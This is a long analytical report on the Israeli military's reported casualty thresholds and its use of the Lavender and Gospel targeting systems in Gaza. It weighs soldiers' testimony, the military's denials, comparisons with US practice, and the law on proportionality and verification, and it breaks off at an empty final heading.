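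A high limit therefore partly made up for poor intelligence. If commanders had refused to approve more than 100 civilian deaths, officers would have had to locate the man more precisely, wait until he moved, or not attack him.

Sources also explained why the military accepted so many civilian deaths to kill a battalion commander, a rank below an army's top leadership. One gave a serious military reason, saying that Hamas's chain of command had broken down and battalion commanders were running much of the fighting themselves. Another said that the number of civilian deaths approved reached three digits because "we were getting more desperate for some kind of successful targeted killing", and added that people saw each success on television. Five of the 15 officers described pressure from political and military leaders to present an image of victory.

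B. told +972 Magazine about a later case, the strike on Shuja'iya Battalion commander Wisam Farhat on 2 December 2023. He said his team knew the strike would kill more than 100 civilians and that this crossed "some red line" for him. By then the limit for low-ranking militants had been down to ten for almost a month, but the tightening had not extended to strikes on commanders.

### The claim of a strike expected to kill 500

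The highest number in any of these accounts comes from the documentary *NAZA*. An anonymous interviewee describes a neighbourhood map on a screen, where staff could select individual buildings and see how many people a strike might harm. He says there was approval for 500 deaths, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The military called this "completely false" and said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill anywhere near that many people.

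The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence for approvals of more than 100. Four officers told the Times about approvals at that level, and several of Abraham's sources gave similar accounts. No witness in the earlier investigations mentioned 500 for a single strike, and the next highest figure is the 300 reported for the strikes on Nofal and Biari. The documented death tolls of single strikes are also far below 500. Those lower tolls don't disprove an approval, since the Jabalia strike killed many fewer people than the number reportedly approved, and the military could have approved a strike without carrying it out.

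According to Zehavi's account of planning sheets, "Naza 500" would be a reason to reduce the expected harm or cancel the strike. An intelligence soldier who saw the figure on a screen might not have known what happened next. But the interviewee describes an approval, not just an estimate. A dated record of approval for a named target would show whether he understood correctly.

According to the military's summary of the film, quoted by Ben Kimon, another speaker gives limits of 20 civilians for a strike on a junior operative and 200 for one on a senior commander. The military denies that its directives ever authorised such fixed numbers. The lower figure matches the order of 7 October. The higher one lies between the Times' "more than 100" and the 300 reported for Biari, so it adds some support for the view that the limit rose with the target's rank.

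### The American cut-off value

The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) describes a US threshold much like Israel's, the Non-Combatant Casualty Value (NCV), which US forces used from 2001 to 2018. The permitted number of expected civilian deaths depended on the target, and a commander who wanted to exceed it had to ask a superior.

To show how unusual the Israeli numbers were, +972 Magazine quotes General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. Gersten told a US defence magazine in 2021 that the NCV for a low-level commander was typically zero, while Osama bin Laden's would have been 30. To carry out a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, he needed special permission from Lloyd Austin, who then headed all US forces in the region.

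| Target | US value, according to Gersten | Reported Israeli value, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking | Typically 0 for a low-level commander | 15 to 20 for any fighter |
| Highest figure given | 30 for Osama bin Laden | About 300 for a battalion commander |
| Who approved about 15 deaths | Head of US Central Command | Mid-ranking officer |

The last row shows the widest gap. A mid-ranking Israeli officer could make alone, many times a day, a decision that an American general had to refer to the head of a regional command. But Israel was fighting a much larger enemy force next to its border, hours after a massacre, and the Israeli military argues that the war is "hardly comparable" to others. Gersten was also describing a single campaign from memory, and other American commanders may have worked with higher values.

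The US-led coalition fighting the Islamic State group in Iraq also killed many civilians despite a low cut-off. The NCV was still in use in March 2017, the deadliest month for civilians that Airwars had recorded before the Gaza war. Like the Israeli limit, it applied to one strike at a time.

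## What the Israeli military denies and how its critics answer

The Israeli military answered the reports in statements between April 2024 and October 2026. Most of these statements describe what its rules require, while the soldiers in the investigations mostly describe what they and their colleagues did. Units can break an army's rules, so a denial and the corresponding allegation may both be true.

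### Whether Lavender identifies operatives

In April 2024, after the Lavender testimony appeared, the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom officers could attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

That last denial is hard to reconcile with Unit 8200's earlier account of its work. In a recorded lecture in February 2023, the unit's head of data science and AI presented a tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool looked for people who resembled known operatives, which amounts to predicting who belongs to an armed group.

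The denial is in the present tense, so the military may have used such a tool in October 2023 and stopped by April 2024. If Lavender instead only stored another program's ratings, it would be a database, as the military says, but the military would still have had a system that made predictions about people.

Neither the April statement nor the IDF's longer paper on the two systems mentions a rating from 1 to 100, a score cutoff or the figure of 37,000. The paper says officers may not treat a person as a target merely because he is in the database. It also says the military regularly updates and verifies the database, although six officers had told the Times that some of the information was out of date.

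The military responded more cautiously to the three officers who told the Times that some units treated a listing in Lavender as proof. In its detailed reply to the newspaper, IDF (2025), the military said it was "currently unaware of such occurrences", that they would breach its protocols, and that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. It also said it could not assess the officers' credibility because they were anonymous. But it did not say that it had searched its own target files for men whose only incriminating evidence was a listing in Lavender, which it could have done without knowing who the officers were.

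Abraham's sources made the more serious claim that the army approved this reliance about two weeks into the war. If so, the officers were following instructions rather than breaching them. The military's paper describes the regulations "in force" when it was published in June 2024, so it does not establish what officers were told in October 2023.

### Whether AI selects targets

In a statement about the documentary *NAZA* on 1 October 2026, the military said that "artificial intelligence has never independently selected targets" (quoted by Ben Kimon). A week earlier, a military official had gone further, telling an Israeli news channel that the military does not use AI to produce lists of targets at all (i24NEWS, *IDF*, 2026).

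The first claim is probably true, and the investigations did not contradict it. In both Abraham's account and the Times', people approved the targets. In its 2025 reply, the military acknowledged that the Times had not described a process without human control. The dispute is about whether the officer who accepted a name had the time, evidence and freedom to reject it. None of the military's statements includes a review time to compare with B.'s 20 seconds.

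The official's broader claim conflicts with the military's earlier publicity. Kochavi, the former chief of staff, had spoken of a machine that produced targets, and in November 2023 the military credited the Gospel with helping it bomb thousands of targets. In its paper, the military still says that the Gospel "suggests" objects for analysts to investigate.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "target". The military now uses it for a person or place that an intelligence officer has approved. By that definition, software cannot produce a target, and an officer who accepts every name after 20 seconds has still identified each target himself. Kochavi used the word for the machine's output. Commanders also had reason to exaggerate the software's abilities before the war, whereas the military has had reason to play them down since the Lavender report.

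In *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, a Fortune article, Meyer (2024) points out that people also decide how much oversight to apply. He noted that more than 50 countries had joined a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but Israel had not. In January 2025 the military said that Israel had recently joined "a prominent international declaration in that field", probably the same one. The US-led declaration is not binding and sets no minimum time for human review.

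### Whether officers had permission to kill a fixed number

The April 2024 statement said the military assesses expected civilian harm and military advantage for each target individually, and does not strike if the harm would be excessive. The 2025 reply made the same point about the order of 7 October 2023, and said the Times had wrongly given the impression of a "sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike".

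But the same reply confirmed that the military uses casualty thresholds. It said that regulations may move the authority to approve attacks between levels of command and require higher approval when the civilian harm estimate "exceeds different thresholds". It called this standard practice in Western militaries. The official who spoke to i24NEWS in 2026 made the same distinction, suggesting that a witness in the film had confused an authorisation threshold, above which a senior officer must approve the attack, with permission to kill that many people.

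Both sides describe a number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer has to ask a superior. The military says officers still had to decide whether each strike below that number was justified, but Abraham's sources said nobody did this for junior operatives. The military's directives may well have required individual assessments that officers, under pressure to hit hundreds of targets a day, did not make.

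The denials also vary in how much they rule out.

| Expected civilian deaths | What the military denies | What its wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Giving "sweeping" or "automatic" permission to risk this many | A mid-ranking officer approving such a strike on his own authority after assessing it |
| More than 100 | Approving any attack at this level that sought only to kill a single Hamas commander | Attacks on a commander together with other fighters or a military site |
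| 200 | Giving automatic permission to risk this many in a strike on a senior commander | Approval of 200 in a particular case |
| 500 | Planning, approving or carrying out any strike expected to kill close to this many | How far below 500 still counts as close |

The military's firmest denial concerns the figure of 500. On 14 September 2026 it added that nobody had credibly claimed during the war that a single strike had killed anywhere near 500 people, Ynet reported. The recorded death tolls are consistent with this. The witness told the filmmakers that there was "once an approval for 500" but did not know how many people died, according to Grobman.

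The denial about 100 is much narrower. The military said it had attacked senior figures while they were operating with lower-ranking militants from important military sites, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. Airwars counted other fighters among the dead in Jabalia, so the strike on Ibrahim Biari could fall outside this denial. But the military had separately called it baseless to say that it approved and carried out a strike expected to kill hundreds of civilians.

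The film's witnesses support the earlier reports on the figure of 20. One says "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", according to a review in The National (2026). A benchmark could be either a threshold for approval or an accepted number of civilian deaths, and the two sides dispute which it was.

Some evidence supports the military's claim that it reviewed strikes individually. Defence sources quoted in Ynet's *IDF* said that officials had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of proportionality concerns or the possible presence of hostages, and that any officer in the process could halt a strike. In its 2025 reply, the military referred to "tens of thousands of targeting missions". The hundreds of rejections would equal at most a few percent of that number if they came from the whole war, but the share could be much higher if they came from a single campaign.

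Zlochin (2026) writes in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that around 100 military lawyers were in place within hours of the 7 October attack to review proposed strikes. If all 100 worked on strikes, each would have had about four a day at the early average of 429 targets a day. This weakens RUSI's argument that there were too many strikes for lawyers to examine each one properly, although the number of lawyers is not evidence of what they examined.

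A better test would be how often officers rejected strikes that were within the threshold. If they weighed each case, they should sometimes have decided that killing an ordinary fighter did not justify killing 12 civilians, even when the threshold was 20. If they almost never did, the threshold worked as a permission, regardless of the directives. The defence sources' figure does not separate rejections of strikes within the threshold from rejections of those above it.

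### What the military concedes about the changed rules

In its first reply to the Times, in December 2024, the IDF called its actions "massive in scale" but said its directives had mandated all of them. It said those directives always required commanders to follow the laws of war and only added further restrictions.

The claim that officers followed their directives counters the suggestion that troops had run out of control, but it also makes the leadership responsible for the scale of the bombing. If it is true, the directives allowed what happened, including strikes that would have needed higher approval in earlier wars.

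In its longer reply in January 2025, the military confirmed more of the Times' account. It said that the Hamas attack had severely strained command and control and required "an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations". It also said that some powers were not delegated down the chain of command, which implies that others were. This is consistent with the Times' finding that mid-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes that had previously needed a superior's approval. The military gave no ranks, numbers or dates in the reply.

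In its reply, the military also said more about casualty estimates than it had told the Times before publication. It acknowledged "occasional" reliance on how many people had left a neighbourhood, and that officers had lacked the time or resources for better methods in "certain phases of the conflict". It maintained that its methods had "high accuracy rates", without giving figures, and that the law requires commanders only to use the information reasonably available to them.

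The military and its critics therefore agree that it sometimes used the neighbourhood method, but they disagree about how often. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times about the model, which doesn't fit well with "occasional" use. An estimate made with limited information in a fast-moving war can be badly wrong even if it is lawful.

The military defended two other practices without denying them. It said that the law does not require a warning strike on the roof, which is compatible with officers' accounts that such warnings became rare. It also said that aircraft can drop unguided bombs precisely, but a bomb dropped precisely on a family's house will still kill the family. It added that a clear majority of the munitions used in strikes were guided. Neither statement about munitions contradicts Abraham's sources, who said that the military usually used unguided bombs against junior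 operatives.

In April 2024 the military also rejected the claim that it had "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". It did not deny bombing men at home with their families. It argued that any member of an armed group's military wing is a lawful target, and that its policy on this had not changed during the war. Its definition of a lawful target may not have changed, but this argument does not address the reported change in practice, in which the military began bombing ordinary fighters at home after previously choosing not to.

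### What the film's witnesses could have known

The military's objections to the 24 people in *NAZA* have changed. On 11 September 2026 the IDF said that nobody could verify whether they had served in the army, and that some of their claims were about strategy that junior soldiers would not know.

On 24 September the military official told i24NEWS that all the witnesses had worked in the first of seven stages, intelligence analysis. He listed the later stages as verification by another intelligence officer, operational planning, legal review, a commander's decision, a last check before the strike, and a review afterwards. The 1 October statement was more careful, saying that the witnesses "usually" described only early stages.

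These positions are hard to reconcile. If the military can't tell whether the witnesses were soldiers, it can't know that all of them worked in one stage. It could draw conclusions from what they described, but it had not seen the full film and relied on press coverage, the filmmakers' public statements and the account of a representative who attended a screening. The military blames the filmmakers for this, saying they did not put the allegations to it beforehand and later refused to give it a copy.

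The Israeli military also complains that the film leaves out the lawyers, the planners who work to reduce civilian harm, and the commanders who approve or reject strikes, according to *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026). An analyst who saw a high first estimate might not know that these people later reduced it, so any figure that a witness saw only on a screen calls for caution.

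The Israeli newspaper Maariv reported on 1 October that the Guardian, which produced the film, rejected as false the description of the witnesses as junior officers who saw only the early stages, and said its reporting rested on classified documents and more than 100 sources. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026), the Guardian said some witnesses had taken part in several stages, including final approval. It said it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources.

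Zlochin doubts this. He points out that the Guardian's headlines called the witnesses intelligence officers, and that the directors say most of them were. But "most" allows for a few people with other roles, so the two descriptions are compatible. He also cites Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who published a rebuttal under his own name, based on strike discussions he attended during the war. Miron's account deserves weight for the meetings he was in, but it can't establish what happened in other units.

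The directors give their clearest example in +972 Magazine, where they write that an officer heard families going about their lives in hundreds of cases and then "gave the clearance to bomb them". This could mean that he authorised the strikes, or that he confirmed the target was at home and left the decision to a commander. Knowing his exact post would show which, but publishing it might identify him.

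A leaked copy of an order that set the limit at 20 would be far stronger evidence than a leaked document showing only that Lavender exists. The Guardian also has an interest in defending a film it produced. The newspaper's checks make it less likely that the witnesses are impostors, but outsiders would need to see the documents to judge the individual claims.

Szor, one of the two directors, told Screen Daily that the military had simply denied earlier press reports and that she hoped Hebrew testimony on camera would be harder to dismiss. But the filmmakers altered the speakers' faces and voices, so Israeli viewers can't identify them any more easily than readers could identify Abraham's earlier sources.

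The military's best criticism of the film as evidence, reported in i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), is that the film cites no directives or records and gives no targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes its witnesses describe. Nobody outside the military can investigate a strike without a date or a place. This criticism does not apply to the Times, which dated two orders to the minute and reviewed military documents, or to +972 Magazine's reporting on strikes against named commanders.

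The witnesses' anonymity also matters less for claims about rules than for claims about single events. The military would need to know which house a story was about before it could disprove it. But it could publish the order of 7 October to disprove the claim that officers could approve strikes risking up to 20 civilians, even without knowing who the witnesses are.

### What the existence of an estimate proves

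Defenders of the military argue that the film treats a safeguard as evidence of wrongdoing. Zlochin notes that Western militaries make the same kind of calculation, known in English as "collateral damage estimation". The Jerusalem Post observes that Abraham's own Lavender report described bombing as subject to a collateral damage check. On this view, an army that did not care how many civilians it killed would have no reason to make such estimates or to require a general's approval for the highest ones.

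This is a sound reply to anyone who treats the estimate as proof that Israel wanted civilians to die. The directors come close to this when they describe the killing of civilians as premeditated and intentional, partly on the grounds that soldiers knew roughly how many people would be killed. But commanders who expect civilian deaths may accept them without wanting them, so the directors need other evidence of intent. They quote the officer who gave clearance as saying, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." This is better evidence of how he understood his work than of what his superiors intended.

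The same argument does not help the military on the threshold, because a check that can protect civilians when the limit is zero can permit many deaths when it is 20. The Jerusalem Post recognises this, and writes that the real dispute is over the limits, the reliability of the estimates, and what happened when an expected toll approached a limit. The military's statements give no figures on any of these, though it should have most of them if it estimated the harm from every strike, as it says it did.

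### The government's reaction to the film

Netanyahu called for a comprehensive investigation into the people who took part in the film, i24NEWS reported. The Israeli Film Council demanded an urgent screening, citing concerns about the film's credibility. The military said its orders require any soldier who witnesses a violation to report it, and that this also applied to the people interviewed for the film.

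An investigation could establish whether the witnesses served where they say they did, which the military claims nobody can verify. But it could also get them punished for revealing secrets, for failing to report violations or for their own part in the strikes. Netanyahu's call makes the soldiers' fear of retaliation look reasonable. It also makes them less likely to come forward and let others check their accounts.

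The film has been free to watch on the Guardian's website since 7 December 2026, so the military no longer has to rely on second-hand accounts of it.

### What the military has not published

The military has not published the orders of 7 and 8 October 2023 or the casualty thresholds that applied at each level of command. It may have good reason to keep current thresholds secret. If Hamas knew the number at which a strike needed a general's approval, it could keep that many civilians around one of its commanders to delay an attack.

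This reason is much weaker for limits that no longer apply. According to the Times, the limit of 20 no longer applied to most strikes by January 2024. General Gersten spoke publicly about the American cut-off values in 2021, three years after US forces stopped using them.

The military has also not said how often officers rejected targets proposed by the Gospel or Lavender. A low rejection rate could mean that the software was accurate or that nobody checked it properly, and comparing it with the reported error rate would help show which. If 10 of every 100 people marked were marked in error and officers rejected only two, at least eight of the 98 people approved would be errors. Publishing the rejection rate would reveal little that Hamas could use.

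The military has not released figures on how many civilians and fighters died in the individual strikes under dispute. It also has not published the estimates officers made beforehand, or the data behind its claim that those estimates were highly accurate.

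## Whether a preset number can satisfy the proportionality rule

The Israeli military says its officers weighed every strike individually, while several soldiers say nobody did this for strikes on junior operatives. The disagreement matters legally because the proportionality rule applies to each attack. The best-known version of the rule is Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian property that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

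Israel has not joined the Protocol but accepts the rule as customary law, according to *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023). The military also says it does not strike when it expects excessive harm. The dispute is therefore about how officers applied the rule, not whether it binds them.

Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Lattimer, who directs a civilian rights organisation, writes the test as an inequality:

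*Expected civilian harm ≤ concrete and direct military advantage anticipated*

Expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage have no common unit, and no treaty sets how many civilian lives the death of one fighter is worth. When officers use a casualty threshold to decide whether a strike is lawful, they give the military advantage a fixed value in civilian deaths. They also leave out part of the civilian harm, because the threshold counts only deaths, while the rule also covers injuries and destroyed homes.

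### The same 15 deaths against two targets

Suppose officers expect a strike on a house to kill 15 civilians, and the casualty threshold is 20. The target could be a junior operative asleep at home, or a battalion commander directing an attack on Israeli troops from inside the house.

If the threshold only determines who may approve a strike, a mid-ranking officer can decide both cases but must weigh each one. Killing the junior operative removes one fighter out of about 30,000, and the officer could well conclude that 15 deaths would be excessive. Killing the commander might disrupt a force of more than a thousand men and save soldiers under fire, so he could reasonably approve that strike. If the threshold replaces the weighing, both strikes go ahead because 15 deaths is below the limit of 20.

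| Threshold | How officers use it | Junior operative, 15 expected deaths | Senior commander, 15 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | To settle who decides | Mid-ranking officer weighs the strike and may well have to refuse | Mid-ranking officer weighs the strike and may approve |
| 20 | Instead of weighing | Strike goes ahead | Strike goes ahead |
| 10 | To settle who decides | A superior weighs the strike and may well have to refuse | A superior weighs the strike and may approve |
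| 10 | Instead of weighing | No strike | No strike |

Lowering the preset number changes which strikes go ahead, but it doesn't make anyone consider what a particular strike would achieve. Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on the civilian harm an attack may be expected to cause. That ceiling differs for every attack, so a single threshold will be too high for some strikes and too low for others.

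Separate thresholds for junior operatives and senior commanders account for the target's rank, but the military advantage of killing men of the same rank can differ greatly. One junior operative may be about to fire a rocket at a town, while another stands guard twice a month.

### Thresholds as guidance to commanders

In response to the New York Times investigation, Charles Wald, a retired US Air Force general, and Geoffrey Corn, formerly the US Army's senior law-of-war adviser, defended the Israeli thresholds in an article published by the Cipher Brief and the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA). They argue that a threshold does not determine whether an attack is lawful, because a strike can be disproportionate below it or proportionate above it. In their view, its purpose is to have a more experienced commander decide when the risk to civilians is greater. They add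 that an officer acting within his limit must still judge whether the strike is proportionate and take all feasible precautions.

They also consider it normal to give lower-ranking officers more authority in a large ground war. Up to five Israeli divisions, about 100,000 troops, were fighting 35,000 to 40,000 armed men, and generals could not have decided every urgent strike themselves.

Militaries have good reason to want preset numbers. Lattimer points out that commanders need rules they can apply under the stress of battle. He traces the American cut-off values partly to a 2001 incident in which a US military lawyer insisted on abandoning a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four civilians were present. Agreeing on a number in advance spares commanders such arguments during an operation.

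Wald and Corn's account of the law is persuasive, and it means the order of 7 October 2023 was not unlawful merely because it contained the number 20. Their account of what officers did is weaker. It relies partly on briefings the Israeli military gave during a visit to Israel. They mention "numerous" proposed attacks that commanders cancelled or suspended but give no figures, and they don't discuss the intelligence officers who said that nobody weighed strikes on junior operatives.

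A high threshold also provides little of the protection they describe. Fewer than 20 civilians died in 88 percent of the fatal incidents that Airwars recorded in October 2023. If officers forecast similar or lower tolls, most deadly strikes would not have reached a more senior commander.

Officers also sometimes confuse the two uses of a number. Lattimer quotes a senior American commander as saying that the US values had become the tool used to "objectively quantify proportionality". Lattimer writes that one of the main criticisms of those values was that they obscured the separate duty to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

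### A standing allowance for junior operatives

Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, responded to the Lavender report in April 2024. He wrote that many Israeli strikes would be war crimes if the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, according to Dawn. Some of those strikes could still be lawful under his reasoning, but killing a junior operative at home usually brings a small military advantage, so an allowance of 15 or 20 deaths will permit many strikes in which the expected civilian harm is excessive.

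Wald and Corn unintentionally support part of this argument. They defend deadly strikes on Hamas commanders by saying that a commander may be a far more significant target than an average fighter. If that significance can justify more civilian deaths, killing an average fighter should justify fewer. Yet the order of 7 October let a mid-ranking officer accept up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on either.

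Lattimer reached a similar conclusion about senior commanders in November 2023, before anyone had reported the thresholds. He examined the Jabalia strike on Ibrahim Biari because the military had disclosed whom it targeted and how. The military said it had aimed between buildings to destroy tunnels and could not have avoided the collapse of nearby buildings. Lattimer argued that if planners counted destroying the tunnels as an advantage, they also had to count the people in the buildings above. He found it hard to imagine American or British military lawyers approving the strike.

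The 126 civilian deaths he cites are about four times the American value of 30 for Osama bin Laden, too small a gap to support his claim that Israeli and American tolerance differ by "several orders of magnitude". The comparison also can't settle the legal question because, as he says, such values are policy and may be stricter than the law.

Even a proportionate strike can be unlawful if officers could feasibly have caused less harm. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that commanders must exhaust precautions before and while weighing harm against advantage. Wald and Corn call precautions the more important rule in practice, but add that an army need not take a precaution that would sacrifice the military advantage. The duty to take precautions applies to the reported practice of bombing ordinary fighters at home "as a first option". If officers could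 have waited for a man to leave his house without losing track of him, the law required them to consider waiting, even if the estimate of civilian casualties there was well below 20.

### Thousands of strikes, each judged alone

Lattimer recalls that the coalition's battles against the Islamic State group in Mosul and Raqqa were described as "death by a thousand proportional strikes". Thousands of civilians died, yet lawyers could defend each strike individually. Article 51(5)(b) refers to "an attack" and contains no separate test for the total civilian harm from a series of attacks.

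Some defences of strikes on junior operatives rely on the benefit of the whole campaign, because killing one foot soldier achieves little unless it contributes to the defeat of Hamas. An officer who counts the benefit of destroying Hamas should also count the civilian deaths needed to achieve it. At 15 civilians for each of 30,000 fighters, that would be 450,000 people, about a fifth of Gaza's population. Nobody proposed this, and many fighters die in combat away from civilians. Still, an allowance that might seem tolerable for one strike cannot be justified by the aim of killing every member of Hamas.

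An average casualty ratio for the whole war cannot show that an individual strike was proportionate. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) recounts that in December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". Suppose that a strike on a house kills one fighter and 20 civilians, and a battle elsewhere kills nine fighters and no civilians. The overall ratio is two to one, but the battle has no bearing on whether the strike was lawful.

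Article 57 of the Protocol covers whole campaigns more generally, requiring armies to take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations. It sets no maximum for civilian casualties, but an army that never adds up those it expects or causes will struggle to show that it took such care. After the high command removed the daily cap, no reported rule required commanders to add up even the expected deaths.

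Making many similar decisions can also change what officers regard as normal. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that fast, AI-assisted targeting may shift the baseline for "reasonable" conduct and "excessive" harm. Their case study is an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed at least 157 people. A casualty threshold could cause a similar shift. If an officer's colleagues every day approve strikes risking 15 civilians, he may come to think any reasonable commander would. Woodcock and Dorsey stress that such a shift does not release a military from its obligations.

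### The duty to verify that a target is a fighter

Officers must establish that a target is lawful before they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that its objectives are not civilians. A low casualty threshold does not meet this requirement. Suppose that Lavender marks a police officer who lives alone. The estimate of civilian deaths at his house would be zero, so the strike would pass even the strictest threshold but still kill a civilian for no military advantage.

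The law does not require certainty, and an officer who makes an honest mistake after taking every feasible step has not broken this rule. No treaty sets a permissible error rate, so Lavender's reported rate of 10 percent is not unlawful in itself. Compliance depends on whether officers could feasibly have done more. Given the size of the military's targeting staff, it is hard to argue that they had only 20 seconds for each check. The military could reply that a slightly longer check would have revealed little about a man whom intelligence staff had never tracked, but in that case officers had little basis for treating him as a fighter.

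Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides target verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. The testimony about Lavender includes possible errors in all three. The data science team counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, the software gave high ratings to people who resembled those workers, and phones led officers to the wrong man.

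Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also objects that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, whereas a high rating from Lavender creates a presumption that he is a target. It concludes that Israeli forces violated the laws of war if they acted on Lavender's output without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. The document does not assess the casualty thresholds. It says that the law permits attacks on valid targets at home, but that it is unclear whether the military considers proportionality when a tracking tool reports that a man has arrived there.

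In *Automating civilian harm* (June 2026), international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak go further, concluding that using such software leads to systematic violations. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock says that setting a score cutoff turns everyone above it into a target. According to the interview's German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), they want such systems shut down immediately.

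Their argument is strongest for units that treated a rating like an order, because whoever set the score cutoff effectively decided whom to attack, knowing that the list included civilians. It is weaker for units that gathered independent evidence on each man and used Lavender only as a lead. In the talk summary *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, Rehak (2026) also says that the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm, but a known error rate does not establish that.

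An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, is more favourable to the military. It recommends training commanders in simulations to spot a system's anomalies and adopting procedures that encourage critical use. It says the Israeli military already has such procedures, but acknowledges that investigators may struggle to examine an incident if the software can't explain its output. Training and procedures could satisfy the duty to verify only if officers have time to use them. *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), warns that AI can generate targets faster than people can validate them.

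### What courts and UN bodies have decided

No court is known to have ruled on the casualty thresholds or on the use of Lavender. The International Court of Justice did not assess the bombing of Gaza in its July 2024 advisory opinion on Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territory. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The published allegations include starvation as a method of warfare and attacks directed against civilians, but not the separate crime of causing excessive incidental harm.

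That court has used the separate charge elsewhere. In March and June 2024, its judges issued warrants against senior Russian defence officials for causing excessive incidental harm to civilians, among other crimes (Nasu, 2025). The crime is harder to prove than a breach of the rule, because the court's statute requires proof that the harm was "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage and that the attacker knew this in advance. An Israeli target file that listed 15 expected deaths would help to prove what the attacker knew.

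UN bodies have commented on the strikes, but they lack the authority of a court. Lattimer reports that after the attacks on Jabalia and Bureij in 2023, the UN human rights office expressed "serious concerns" that neither side was respecting distinction and proportionality. In a June 2024 study of six Israeli attacks, the office concluded that Israel may have repeatedly violated the laws of war. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites an April 2024 statement in which UN experts deplored the "purported" use of AI. Such experts, including Saul, are independent and do not speak for the UN as a whole.

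If a case reached a court, the judges would have to decide who was responsible. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, use Gaza to argue that AI systems are opening an "accountability chasm", and they urge judges to adapt the rules on command responsibility and on helping others to commit crimes. Responsibility would depend partly on the threshold's purpose. If officers had to weigh each strike, an officer who failed to do so bears much of the blame. If the leadership told them that up to 20 civilian deaths per strike were acceptable, the generals who issued the order had in effect judged thousands of strikes proportionate before anyone knew who was in the houses.

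## What the case shows about limits that their users can change

No report describes the generals needing consent from anyone outside the military to change the casualty threshold. That makes it a configurable constraint, a limit on what a system or organisation may do, with a value that someone inside the organisation can change. A lorry's speed limiter is another example, if the haulage company can reset it. The reported targeting process contained at least six such values.

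| Value | Who reportedly could change it | How fast | Whether anyone outside the chain of command would have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cutoff | Unit 8200's data science staff set it before the war; nobody has said who approved wartime changes | Within a day | No sign of it; no cutoff value is public |
| Depth of human review | The army, for junior operatives; units also kept their own standards | After one sample check, two weeks into the war | No sign of it before the press reports of April 2024 |
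| Occupancy assumption | Nobody has said who adopted the formula or could replace it | The share of residents moved with phone data; warnings about the formula changed little for weeks | American special operations officers, by November 2023 |
| Casualty threshold | The high command; lower commands may have set stricter limits | About seven hours after the Hamas attack began | American officials reportedly saw the numbers approved for strikes on Hamas leaders |
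| Cumulative cap | The high command | It imposed the cap on 8 October 2023 and removed it two days later | No sign of it before December 2024 |
| Rank that may approve | The high command | In the same order as the threshold | No sign of it before December 2024 |

"No sign" means only that none of the reports mentions an outsider who knew. A secret briefing to ministers or a parliamentary committee would not appear in them.

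The high command's decisions are the best documented, with dates and, in two cases, the exact minute. Much less is known about the settings that people lower in the chain of command could change. B. did not say how far the score cutoff fell on days without targets, and at least eight officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that checks varied from unit to unit. The officer who added about 1,200 people to a tracking list told +972 Magazine that "such decisions were not made at high levels". An inspector who read only the high command's orders would have missed these lower-level decisions.

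The limits in this case were orders and working practices. No soldier described a computer that enforced the casualty threshold, so any lesson for limits written into software is an inference. Software could be stricter than an order, because it can block an officer who would ignore one. Kingsley et al. report that a dozen officers recalled some colleagues becoming less careful about protocol after 7 October. But an administrator can change a software limit for every user at once, perhaps without their noticing, while an order has to reach the people who carry it out, and some of them may later describe it to a journalist.

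The score cutoff is the closest thing in the case to a real software setting. Woodcock describes it as one in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, but has not seen the military's version.

### Ten invented houses

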